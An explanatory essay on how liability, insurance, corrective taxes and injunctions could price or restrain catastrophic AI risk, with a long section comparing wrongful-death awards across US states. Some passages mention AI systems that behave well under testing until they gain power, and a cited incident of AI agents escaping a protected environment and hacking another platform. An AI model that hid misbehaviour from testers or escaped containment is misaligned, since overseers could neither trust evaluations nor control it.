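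A developer might still lose more from a higher fee than it gained from the survey payment. Trout proposes either raising the payments a great deal or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, its answers would affect only its competitors' fees, which it has no reason to keep low unless the developers have all agreed to lie. He would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

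The money could pay for safety research, which developers underfund because their competitors benefit from it too. Trout would have the government match private contributions using a formula that favours projects with many backers. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing to a $4 million contribution from one developer alone.

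The scheme has two weaknesses. First, the survey rewards experts for answering sincerely, but sincere answers can be wrong. If the experts overestimate the risk tenfold, every developer pays ten times too much, whereas juries' mistakes at least vary from case to case. Second, the fee may not reward care. Trout criticises the American government's old fees for nuclear plants because they depended on power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plants more safely. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question covers any AI trained with a given amount of it. A careless developer would then pay the same as a careful one that used the same amount of compute. To reward care, the experts would have to assess each developer separately, and Trout mentions individual fees only in passing.

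Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private AI risks, since AI does not clearly provide a public good in the way that vaccines and renewable energy do. Trout's scheme partly answers this, because taxpayers already bear the risk without compensation and the scheme would collect a fee for it. But neither the government nor a developer could pay claims after human extinction, so for that risk the fee would be purely a tax.

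### Private insurers as inspectors

Trout later considered whether private insurers could do this work, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. By then he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk. The company did not fund the research.

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more accidents than moral hazard causes. Trout concludes that this can happen only if the company was already taking too little care and the insurer has the means and motive to correct that.

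He thinks frontier AI developers fit the first description because they are racing each other for a huge market, they share the benefits of safety research with competitors, and their founders tend to be optimists. He expects insurers to help most where the victims of a catastrophe are strangers rather than customers.

The second condition is harder to meet. Insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few very large policies, especially ones above about $100 million. They also do better when they specialise in one industry or are mutuals, which their customers own. Competition can weaken their efforts, because an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a cheaper rival.

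He concludes that insurers will not regulate frontier AI well unless governments intervene. He would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not let them buy it from their own subsidiaries. He would also bar insurers from excluding biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so he wants the developers to form a mutual. If they didn't form one, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly.

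This would give each company an inspector, but it would not put a full price on a catastrophe. At $14.2 million a life, $2 billion covers about 140 deaths. If the chance of a catastrophe that kills one million people is 1 in 100,000, the insurer's expected payout for it is only $20,000, while the expected harm is $142 million. A nervous insurer might charge far more than $20,000, but it could lose no more than $2 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could cover losses above the insurer's limit and demand security measures, transparency and contributions in return. Somebody would have to work out how large the remaining harm was before those contributions could price it.

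*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* matters here because it sets out the usual tests for whether insurers can cover a risk at all.

The tests in that 2026 paper include whether losses happen by chance, whether the largest possible loss has a limit, and whether customers can afford the premium. The loss from an AI catastrophe has no obvious upper limit, so any private policy has to set one.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

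Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to do little to improve AI safety, based on the record of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers judged customers' security by questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little on premiums. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept investigation findings out of the record, so insurers often could not tell which safeguards had worked.

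Schwarcz and Wolff think many AI risks will be even harder to insure. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI to write the malware, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws like California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Its penalties are capped at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, which is less than $20,000 a death. These fines are too small to put a full price on deaths, and the law is useful instead for the information it produces.

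Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved, and now continuously scan customers' systems and require proven safeguards. He adds that insurers can test an AI system cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Such tests may show that a system can cause harm, but they are weaker evidence of how often it will, and a system that behaves well until it has more power could pass them. Trout also argues that even a premium based only on a company's size discourages reckless expansion, because it rises as the company grows, although it does not reward care.

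### A corrective tax

A premium of that kind works much like a tax. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) examine taxes that would charge AI companies for the harm they do to others. Companies already know how to pay taxes, and governments know how to audit them. Congress can also pass a tax bill by a simple majority, while a minority of senators can block most other bills. The revenue could pay for the inspectors and tests that AI regulation needs. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a supplement to other rules.

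One of their main examples is the electricity and water that data centres use, which utilities already measure. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk that way, so a tax would have to fall on something else, such as compute. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute, but one model has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of killing one million people and the other has a 19-in-1,000,000 chance. The expected harms are $14.2 million and about $270 million. A tax based on the average would charge each developer $142 million. The safer developer would pay ten times what it should, and the more dangerous one about half. If the second developer halved its risk, it would prevent about $135 million of expected harm, but its tax would stay the same.

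Such a tax could still discourage developers from training too many large models, while safety rules and lawsuits address how carefully they train each one. But calculating even the average in this example requires knowing the probabilities. Tran argues that AI involves Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can reliably say how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. If so, a government could choose a tax rate that reduced the danger, but it could not show that the rate covered the full harm.

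### Who can estimate the risk?

Regulators, insurers and tax authorities need much the same estimate as Weil's juries, but they differ in what they can find out.

A court can examine how a particular system failed, and the victims' lawyers have good reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan notes that the complaint over Adam Raine's death alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. But a court learns about such failures only after somebody has been hurt, and it learns mainly about the company that was sued.

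A regulator can require every developer to submit reports in advance, including reports of failures that never lead to a lawsuit. But it depends heavily on the developers' expertise and doesn't lose money if it underestimates the risk.

An insurer does lose money, and it can compare its customers with one another. Trout's best evidence that this matters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in every 20,000 years, and the accident record later showed that the insurers' estimate was closer. Estimates could be checked this way because many reactors ran for many years, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers can also overlook a danger. Before the September 11,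 2001 attacks, American insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost the industry $32.5 billion.

Developers know most about their own systems. Trout's survey would let them report how dangerous they think a system is without revealing the technical secrets behind that judgment. Of these methods, only the survey would pay them to be candid, but it could only collect what they and the other experts already know.

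A regulator setting a safety rule can use a rougher estimate, since it needs to know only whether the rule is worth its cost. A $50 million safeguard that would halve the risk of killing one million people is worth requiring if the chance of the catastrophe is above about 1 in 142,000. A regulator that believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000 still makes the right decision. It makes the wrong one only if its estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of that threshold. For example, if the true chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the regulator makes the developer spend $50 million to prevent about $7 million of expected harm.

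## The view that damages are the wrong tool for pricing lives

Regulators, insurers and Weil's juries all need an estimate of what a risk of death costs. Some critics object to using damages for this, arguing that damages exist to compensate and that the sum that compensates a family differs from the sum that deters a company. Others argue that a company should not be free to endanger lives just because it can pay.

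### Repairing a wrong

Corrective justice is the idea that someone who wrongs another person owes that person repair. Aristotle described it in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where a judge restores the equality that a wrong has upset between two people. Some modern philosophers of law think it explains tort law better than economics does. A tort claimant has to show that this defendant wronged her, and the damages go to her. If deterrence were the only purpose of tort law, courts would have no obvious reason to wait for a victim and could make every careless driver pay, including those who hit nobody.

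On this view, damages should equal the victim's loss. A doctor whose carelessness costs a patient $100,000 owes her $100,000. If only one such patient in sixteen wins, Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would raise her award to $1.6 million. She has no claim to the extra $1.5 million, because it represents harm to fifteen other people.

Weil's punitive damages are even further from repairing a harm. In his drug trial example, each participant would receive $20 million because of a catastrophe that nobody suffered, so the company owes nobody repair for it. Someone who believes in corrective justice can still want the company to pay for the danger it created, but through a fine, a fee or a tax.

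Economists can reply that tort law has several purposes and that American courts have long awarded punitive damages, which don't repair any harm. This is a good reply to the claim that corrective justice describes all of American law, but it doesn't explain why the victim should receive the money meant for deterrence.

### Insurance that nobody would buy

The economist W. Kip Viscusi reached a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of justice. His *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (2000) criticised expert witnesses who used the VSL to calculate hedonic damages, an award for the lost enjoyment of life. He treats compensation as insurance that customers buy with the product, because a company that expects to pay damages when its product kills someone will add the expected cost to the price. The right amount of compensation is therefore the amount of cover its customers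 would choose.

Insurance is worth buying if the money will do more good after an accident than before it. A parent's death leaves a family short of income, so many parents insure against it. But no payout can help the parent, and cover beyond the lost income would leave the family richer than before. Viscusi extends this reasoning to injuries. He cites estimates that, apart from covering medical care and rehabilitation, money adds less to people's well-being after an accident than before it. If so, people would not choose to insure against pain either.

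Suppose a man gives his family $40,000 a year and has 25 years left to work. Like a worker in one of Viscusi's examples, he would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $500. Ignoring interest, the two sums are:

- **Compensation:** $40,000 × 25 years = **$1 million**
- **Deterrence:** $500 ÷ (1/10,000) = **$5 million**

Suppose he buys a product that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing him. Cover of $1 million would add $100 to the price, and he might well want it for his family's sake. Cover of $5 million would add $500. Viscusi thinks that much cover is clearly too much, because it far exceeds the life insurance most people choose to buy. Yet the same man would pay $500 to remove the risk altogether, because he values staying alive more than a payment to his heirs.

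An award of $1 million therefore gives the company too little reason to be careful, while an award of $5 million makes customers pay for insurance they don't want. The gap between the two amounts is widest when the victim supported nobody. By this reasoning, a teenager's family would receive little or nothing for lost income, although his death was as worth preventing as anyone else's.

The insurance argument is weaker when the victim isn't a customer. A pedestrian killed by a self-driving van never bought anything from the company, so a $5 million award doesn't force her to pay for cover she didn't want. The van's customers pay instead, and they should if the price is to reflect the danger to other people. Her heirs receive more than she would have insured them for, but at no cost to her. Most victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't be customers either, so the argument is weakest for the cases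 with the largest damages.

Viscusi also saw a practical reason for awards above the financial loss. American plaintiffs' lawyers typically keep a third of the award, so a family that lost $1 million needs $1.5 million to break even. He examined more than 10,000 product liability claims and found that payments for pain and suffering roughly matched the expected lawyers' fees.

### Separating the two sums

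Viscusi wanted courts to use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide whether a company had been careless. If the VSL is $5 million, a company should be liable for rejecting a safety measure that costs $3 million per life saved, but not for rejecting one that costs $8 million per life saved.

This gives the court the right standard of care but may not make the company meet it. Suppose the $3 million measure would prevent every death the product causes. A company that rejects it and pays each family $1 million saves $2 million per death. Some further payment has to make up the difference, and Viscusi suggested that the VSL could guide punitive damages, mainly as an upper limit. He and Joni Hersch later developed a proposal along these lines.

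Jurors may not use the value of a life as Viscusi hoped. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. According to Viscusi, the jurors thought it reckless that a company engineer had weighed the cost of safety against a value of life. Viscusi also described cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Some read that the company had valued a life at $3 million, the figure they were told the government used for car safety. They were somewhat more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded larger amounts, than people who read about a company that used a lower figure, such as $200,000.

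The company could instead pay $5 million, with $1 million going to the family and the rest to the state. This produces the right sum for each purpose, but it gives the family no more reason to sue than a $1 million award would. The family and the company could also settle privately for $2 million, which would leave both better off and the state with nothing.

### Rights that the owner can refuse to sell

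Even if courts could calculate both sums perfectly, some people would object to letting companies buy the right to endanger others. Lawyers usually discuss this in terms taken from Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right has to buy it at a price the owner accepts, and the owner may refuse. Under a liability rule, other people may violate the right without asking, as long as they pay what a court decides it was worth. For example, a builder who wants a woman's house has to persuade her to sell, while a driver who dents her car does not need her consent but has to pay for the repair.

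Calabresi and Melamed saw a use for both property rules and liability rules. A liability rule makes sense for road accidents because a driver can't bargain in advance with everyone he might hit. But if a thief only had to pay for what he took, owners would lose the power to refuse to sell, so the law punishes him as well.

Damages protect life with a liability rule, which allows a developer to put people at risk as long as it pays for any harm. At Weil's figure of $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of death adds $10 in expected damages for each person exposed. A developer that still expected a profit could go ahead without asking the people at risk. Many of them might refuse the risk at any price, since someone else chose it and will keep the profit.

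The value of a statistical life (VSL) doesn't answer this objection when the risk is large. Viscusi stressed that it describes only trades over small risks. The payment people would demand grows faster than the risk, and perhaps no sum would make someone accept certain death. A worker who takes $500 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying has not shown that he would take $2.5 million for a 50% risk, though both work out to $5 million per life.

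But a society couldn't function if every stranger could veto every risk, because one person in eight billion could then stop any AI system or any car journey. Someone has to decide for everybody which risks are unacceptable. Legislatures usually do this, but a court can also do it with an injunction, which orders someone to stop (or sometimes start) doing something. To get one before trial, an American plaintiff normally has to show that she is likely to win, that she will probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest.

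### The collider case

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, studied what he called the most extreme request for such an order. The Large Hadron Collider is a 17-mile ring under Switzerland and France in which CERN, a European physics laboratory, smashes particles together. Some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, though physicists expected any such black holes to vanish. Opponents sued, but no court ever ruled on whether the collider was safe. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN is immune from legal process in its host countries.

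Johnson considered what a judge should do if a case like this got past those obstacles. She would not understand the physics, and she would struggle to find a neutral expert because every physicist had a personal stake, either in a career or in the planet's survival. The usual cost-benefit analysis also fails when one possible outcome is the destruction of the Earth.

He proposed that the judge examine how far to trust the scientists instead of trying to settle the science. She would ask whether the theory behind their safety case might be wrong, whether they might have made mistakes in their work, whether they had been too ready to believe good news or had neglected possible dangers, and whether anything had biased them. The theory matters in the collider's case because a 2003 safety study for CERN relied on the prediction that tiny black holes evaporate, which nobody had observed. A review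 in 2008 added evidence from dense stars, which have survived bombardment by cosmic rays.

The chance that scientists have made an error can matter more than the risk they calculate. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious error, and the real chance in those cases is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

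Johnson named AI among the technologies that might bring the next such case. The evidence would differ, because CERN's scientists assured the public that their machine was safe, while the heads of several AI companies have warned that their technology could be catastrophic. A warning about one's own product is usually more believable than a reassurance, although it can also advertise the product's power.

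### The suit to halt frontier AI

Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other nonprofits brought such a case on November 12, 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also cites a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform.

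The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's November securities filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That is close to Weil's definition of an uninsurable risk, but the plaintiffs use the warning to argue for stopping development instead of pricing its risks.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under it, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the companies' models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

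- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- using or releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- using or releasing models that break into other people's computers
- using or releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means harming the health or comfort of the public at large.

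The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The other would stop the companies from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research into more capable ones. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

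Some states have asked for narrower orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to stop the company developing new models without outside oversight. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report the attorney general's view that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values.

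### What a judge would still have to estimate

A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction still has to estimate probabilities. Suppose a new system would bring the public $10 billion of benefits but might kill one million people, a loss of $14.2 trillion at $14.2 million a life. By the economists' reckoning, stopping it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,400. Like a regulator setting a safety rule, the judge needs to know only whether the risk is above that threshold. But if the judge stops the system when the chance is really 1 in 100,000, the order gives up $10 billion of benefits to prevent $142 million of expected harm.

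Even someone who rejects that calculation because she thinks lives should not be for sale needs some idea of the odds. Otherwise she would have to stop every machine that anyone could imagine causing a disaster, including the collider, which has shown no sign of making a black hole since it began colliding particles in 2009. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, makes a related criticism of the November suit. He finds the evidence of control problems persuasive, but points out that people use aircraft and medicines even though nobody fully understands them. He thinks the controls need to be good enough for the probability and severity of the harm.

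A ban also gives no weight to the benefits it prevents. If the banned system would have detected cancers early enough to save 1,000 people a year, those deaths should count against the ban. In a pollution dispute, a property rule can account for lost benefits because a neighbour who wins an injunction can agree to lift it if the factory pays enough. Four nonprofits can't sell consent on behalf of everyone AI might kill, so the lost benefits count only if the judge weighs them.

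In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court weighed the value of a cement plant against the harm its dust did to neighbours. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the permanent damage to the neighbours came to $185,000. The court let the plant keep operating once its owner had paid them. The ruling let the company buy a right that the neighbours could otherwise have refused to sell, which is what critics of damages dislike. This remedy was also possible only because the neighbours would be alive to receive the money.

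Supporters of a halt can answer that it mostly delays benefits, and that a judge can lift an injunction later, whereas deaths can't be reversed. In the cancer example, a one-year pause would lead to 1,000 deaths, which is many but far fewer than a million. The strength of this answer depends on whether developers use the pause to make the technology safer. An injunction also binds only the companies in the case, so a developer that nobody had sued could carry on and take the lead. The companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, either. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* describes a separate suit that accuses four of them of breaking antitrust law by making such an agreement.

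Florida's request would sacrifice less than a complete halt would, because OpenAI could keep developing new models under outside oversight. But the overseers would have to estimate each model's risk to decide whether it was safe enough.

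## What courts award when someone is killed

American courts base damages for a death mainly on what the survivors lost, so the awards for two people killed in the same accident can be very different.

### The first wrongful death laws

The common law also gave the victim's family no claim for the death itself. In *Baker v. Bolton*, an English case from 1808, a stagecoach overturned and a passenger's wife died about a month later. The judge let the husband recover for the loss of her company only until the day she died. American courts came to apply the same rule. In 1847, New York became the first state to pass a wrongful death statute, according to a sponsor's memo for a later reform bill (New York State Senate, 2011).

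Posner and Sunstein describe two ways that states measure the financial loss. Some use the loss to dependants, which is roughly the support they would have received if the victim had lived. Others use the loss to the estate, which is everything the victim would have earned in a natural lifetime, minus her expenses.

Suppose an engineer with no dependants earns $100,000 a year, spends $70,000 of it on herself and has 30 years left to work when she is killed. The loss to dependants is zero, and the loss to her estate is $30,000 × 30, or $900,000. Neither measure covers the $2.1 million she would have spent on herself, which is the part of her income she would have enjoyed most directly.

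Most states also allow damages for the family's emotional loss. Newsday counts 48 that do, all but New York and Alabama. Colorado's statute, for example, covers grief, loss of companionship and emotional stress.

### Suffering before death

The estate's claim for pain before death could matter a great deal in a lawsuit over a chatbot, because a user may suffer for months before dying by suicide.

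California, where many AI companies have their headquarters and many of these lawsuits are likely to be filed, recently stopped letting estates claim for the victim's pain and suffering. A 2021 law had temporarily allowed these claims, but DLA Piper's *SB 447 has expired* (2026) explains that this ended on December 31, 2025. An estate that sues after that date can recover only the victim's economic losses before death, such as medical bills and lost wages, and sometimes punitive damages. A bill to extend the law passed the state Senate in June 2025, but LegiScan's *CA SB29* (2025) records that the Assembly moved it to its inactive file in September.

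The date of filing therefore decides whether the estate can claim for the suffering. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, so the old rule covers their case. If they had waited until January 2026, his estate could have claimed nothing for his suffering. A family that filed only a wrongful death claim before the deadline can't recover these damages by adding a survival claim now, because courts treat the two as separate claims for separate injuries, according to DLA Piper.

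Goodman (2025), in *Potential Expansion of Right to Sue to Recover Certain Personal Injury Damages*, reports that by 2020 only Arizona, Colorado, Florida and Idaho shared California's rule barring estates from recovering non-economic damages. The rule doesn't affect the family's own wrongful death claim, so Californian parents can still seek damages for the loss of their child's company.

### New York pays only for financial loss

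New York does the opposite, allowing an estate to claim for the victim's pain before death but not allowing the family to claim for grief or lost companionship. The statute, in the New York State Senate's *Amount of recovery*, still limits survivors to compensation for "pecuniary injuries", meaning financial losses.

An appellate opinion by Justice Crane lists the losses that courts compensate: lost support, services, voluntary help, expected inheritance, and medical and funeral costs. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Grieving Families Act 2026*, adds the guidance a parent would have given young children, which juries can value at a substantial sum. Tenenbaum represents injured people in New York, so he has an interest in larger awards, but defence lawyers don't dispute his account of the rule.

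Newsday illustrates the rule with Ryan Kiess, a volunteer firefighter who died in a car crash in 2021, aged 25. He had no wife or children, so the law values his life below that of a married stockbroker with two young children. Only relatives who would inherit under the state's default rules can benefit from a claim, and Tenenbaum has seen stepchildren get nothing while an estranged blood relative qualified.

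The Grieving Families Act would change most of this. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have deleted the word "pecuniary" and let survivors claim for grief, anguish and lost companionship. It would also have extended the right to claim to domestic partners and people who had acted as a parent or child to the victim, and given families three years to sue instead of two. It would have applied to deaths since January 2022.

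Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on December 5, 2025. She had already vetoed earlier versions in January 2023, December 2023 and December 2024. Her main reason each time was cost, and in 2025 she warned of higher insurance premiums and more financial stress for hospitals. The state Senate had passed the 2025 bill by 51 votes to 10, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature never attempted an override.

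Hochul's objection to higher premiums looks weak if liability is meant to deter, because premiums are how the cost of a death is supposed to reach the hospital or company that risks causing it. The veto is easier to defend on Viscusi's view that customers pay for damages through higher prices. Few people buy insurance to compensate their relatives for grief, and the bill would have made every patient in New York pay for that coverage.

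Legislators introduced an identical bill in 2026, but neither house voted on it before the session ended on June 5, so the financial-loss rule remains in force. MLMIC, a malpractice insurer that lobbied against the bill, lists it as inactive in its *Albany Report* (2026). The insurer expects another fight in 2027 because the state's trial lawyers have promised a vigorous campaign (*Open Bar*, 2026).

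### Caps on awards

In most states the family can claim for emotional loss, but some legislatures limit how much it can receive. Caps usually apply to non-economic damages, punitive damages or both, but not to lost income or medical bills. A few caps cover the whole award.

Colorado has one of the more detailed schemes. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Raise Damage Limit Tort Actions* (2024), a law that took effect in January 2025 set a limit of $2.125 million for wrongful death, which will rise with inflation from 2028. The text of the statute, available from the legal database Counsel Stack, shows that this figure works in two ways:

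- If the victim left a spouse, a child under 18 or a parent who depended on her, the limit covers only non-economic damages. The family can recover any amount of lost income as well.
- If she left none of these, the limit covers the entire award, including lost income.

Colorado allows only one wrongful death lawsuit for each victim, so a widow and four children share a single limit on non-economic damages. The limit does not apply if the death was a felonious killing, a category meant for crimes such as murder and manslaughter. It would still protect an AI company that was merely careless.

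Colorado also limits punitive damages, which are available only for fraud, malice or wilful and wanton conduct. They normally can't exceed the compensation, but a judge can allow up to three times that amount if the defendant continued the same conduct during the lawsuit. These limits are a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. In his drug trial example, a one-to-one limit would cut each participant's punitive damages from $20 million to $100,000.

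Legislatures often set lower caps for medical malpractice. In Colorado, the limit on non-economic damages for a patient's death is $810,000 for mistakes made in 2026, and it will rise each year to $1.575 million in 2029. California caps damages for malpractice but not in most other cases. The American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2025) gives California's limit for a patient's death as $600,000 in 2025, rising to $1 million. Indiana limits the entire malpractice award, including lost income, to $1.8 million.

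Suppose a hospital in Colorado relies on an AI system that misses a tumour, and the patient dies. The malpractice cap protects health-care professionals and institutions. The system's developer is probably neither, so the family could seek up to $2.125 million from the developer for the same emotional loss. This gives the family's lawyers a reason to blame the software and the hospital a reason not to object.

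Faegre Drinker's *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases* (2024), a survey of injury lawsuits over defective products, lists Arizona, Arkansas, Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Wyoming as states whose constitutions forbid caps. Judges have struck down caps in several others, including Alabama, where the supreme court held that they violate the right to a jury trial. Faegre Drinker lists no cap of either kind for such lawsuits in New York. But the state's 2026 budget limited pain-and-suffering damages in certain motor vehicle cases, as Pennello (2026) reports in *The New York State Bar Association’s Government Relations 2026 Legislative Session Update*. Tenenbaum notes that the new limit excludes deaths.

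### Three deaths in one elevator

Suppose an AI system controls the elevators in an apartment block. It fails, and an elevator falls, killing three unrelated people: a 40-year-old mother who earns $60,000 a year, an eight-year-old boy and a retired man of 78. The calculation below compares what the company would owe in New York, Colorado and California, which represents the states without a general cap. It rests on these assumptions:

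- The accident happens in 2026, the company is fully liable, and nobody wins punitive damages.
- All three die instantly, so their estates have no claim for pain.
- Each state measures financial loss by the loss to survivors, and future wage growth cancels out interest.
- Each funeral costs $15,000.
- The mother leaves a husband and young children. She would have worked for 25 more years and spent a quarter of her pay on herself. Her housework and guidance are worth $20,000 a year for ten years.
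- The boy's parents don't depend on him. Raising him would have cost them more than any help he would have given them.
- The retired man is a widower who spends his whole pension on himself. He would have looked after his daughter's children for another eight years, which saves her $5,000 a year.
- Where the law allows it, the jury values each family's lost companionship at $3 million.

The mother's family loses $45,000 a year for 25 years, or $1,125,000. Her lost housework and guidance add $200,000 and the funeral adds $15,000, for a total financial loss of $1.34 million. The boy's parents lose only the cost of the funeral. The retired man's daughter loses $40,000 worth of childcare and the cost of the funeral, a total of $55,000.

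| Victim | New York | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, 40 | $1,340,000 | $3,465,000 | $4,340,000 |
| Boy, 8 | $15,000 | $2,125,000 | $3,015,000 |
| Retired man, 78 | $55,000 | $2,125,000 | $3,055,000 |

New York awards only the financial loss, while California adds the full $3 million. In Colorado, the mother's family receives $2.125 million for lost companionship on top of its financial loss. The other two victims left no spouse, young child or dependent parent, so the most their families can receive for all their losses is $2.125 million.

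The $3 million is invented, and a real jury might award far more or less. The law gives juries little guidance, so actual awards vary widely. Posner and Sunstein's examples include $10,000 for a 77-year-old in New York and $1.75 million for an 81-year-old in Washington, D.C. But the New York column would be the same whatever figure we chose. Even if the jury thought the boy's companionship was worth $30 million to his parents, the parents would still receive $15,000.

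### Why the child and the pensioner come out so low

The boy had perhaps 70 years left to live, more than the other two victims combined. New York's rule doesn't count the value of those years to him, because the claim belongs to his parents. Tenenbaum writes that courts subtract the money parents save by not having to raise the child, and that explaining this calculation to them is the worst conversation in his practice. The award for the retired man is low because he had stopped earning and nobody relied on his pension.

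In a state that measured the loss to the estate, a court would award more for the boy's death. If he would have earned $60,000 a year for 45 years and saved $10,000 of it each year, his estate would receive $450,000, plus the cost of the funeral. This measure would add nothing for the retired man, because he was spending his whole pension.

Judges and juries sometimes soften the rule. Posner and Sunstein note that some courts allow a high value for a child's household chores, although the chores are trivial in most modern families. This gets money to the parents, but a company can't easily predict when a court will do this.

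The mother's award depends just as heavily on her circumstances, even though she loses the same number of years in each case. If she had supported nobody and would have left no savings, New York's figure for her would also be $15,000. If she had earned $600,000 a year instead of $60,000, it would be about $11.5 million.

These differences affect which precautions a company has a financial reason to take. Suppose an elevator has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing one passenger, and a $100 annual inspection would remove the risk. In a New York office used by people like the mother, the inspection saves the company an expected $134 a year in damages, so the company pays for it. In a New York primary school, the expected saving is only $1.50, so the company has no financial reason to inspect. In a California primary school, the saving is about $300, and the company would pay for the inspection.

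Negligence law partly corrects this. A court may decide that any reasonable company would have inspected the school's elevator, but if the only penalty is $15,000, the company still saves money by skipping the inspection and paying when a child dies. Punitive damages could eliminate that saving, but the family would have to show something worse than ordinary carelessness.

### When killing costs less than maiming

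Now suppose the elevator has an emergency brake that slows the fall. The boy survives with severe brain damage. He needs care that costs $100,000 a year for 50 years, a total of $5 million. He also loses the $60,000 a year he would have earned over 45 years of work, a total of $2.7 million. The company owes him $7.7 million before the jury adds anything for pain, more than 500 times what it would have owed in New York if he had died.

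Damages for the mother are also higher if she survives but can never work again. She can claim her full pay of $1.5 million, including the quarter she would have spent on herself, and $3 million for thirty years of care at $100,000 a year. That makes $4.5 million before any award for pain, compared with $1.34 million for her death in New York and $4.34 million in California.

A living victim can claim for all her lost pay, for decades of care and for the pain and disability still to come. If she dies, most of these claims end, and her family can claim instead for its own smaller financial loss and, in most states, its emotional loss. A company that looked only at its expected damages would therefore have a reason not to fit a brake that turned deaths into severe injuries, because it would owe more for the injuries. Few companies would reason so coldly, and a jury that saw an internal memo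 with this reasoning would probably award punitive damages. But the incentive could still influence a company that never writes it down.

Some caps widen the gap between awards for injuries and awards for deaths. Faegre Drinker reports that Maine limits damages for wrongful death but not for injuries from defective products. Louisiana's $500,000 cap on malpractice awards doesn't apply to the cost of future medical care, which only a surviving patient needs.

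In California, a lawsuit can lose much of its value if the injured person dies before it ends, an effect Insurance Journal (2026) describes as the "death discount". A temporary law removed the discount for several years, but it applies again to lawsuits filed since January 2026. Suppose a woman with cancer sues the developer of a diagnostic system that missed her tumour, and a jury would award her $1 million for pain. If the developer delays the verdict until after her death, it does not have to pay that $1 million, although her family can then bring its own wrongful death claim.

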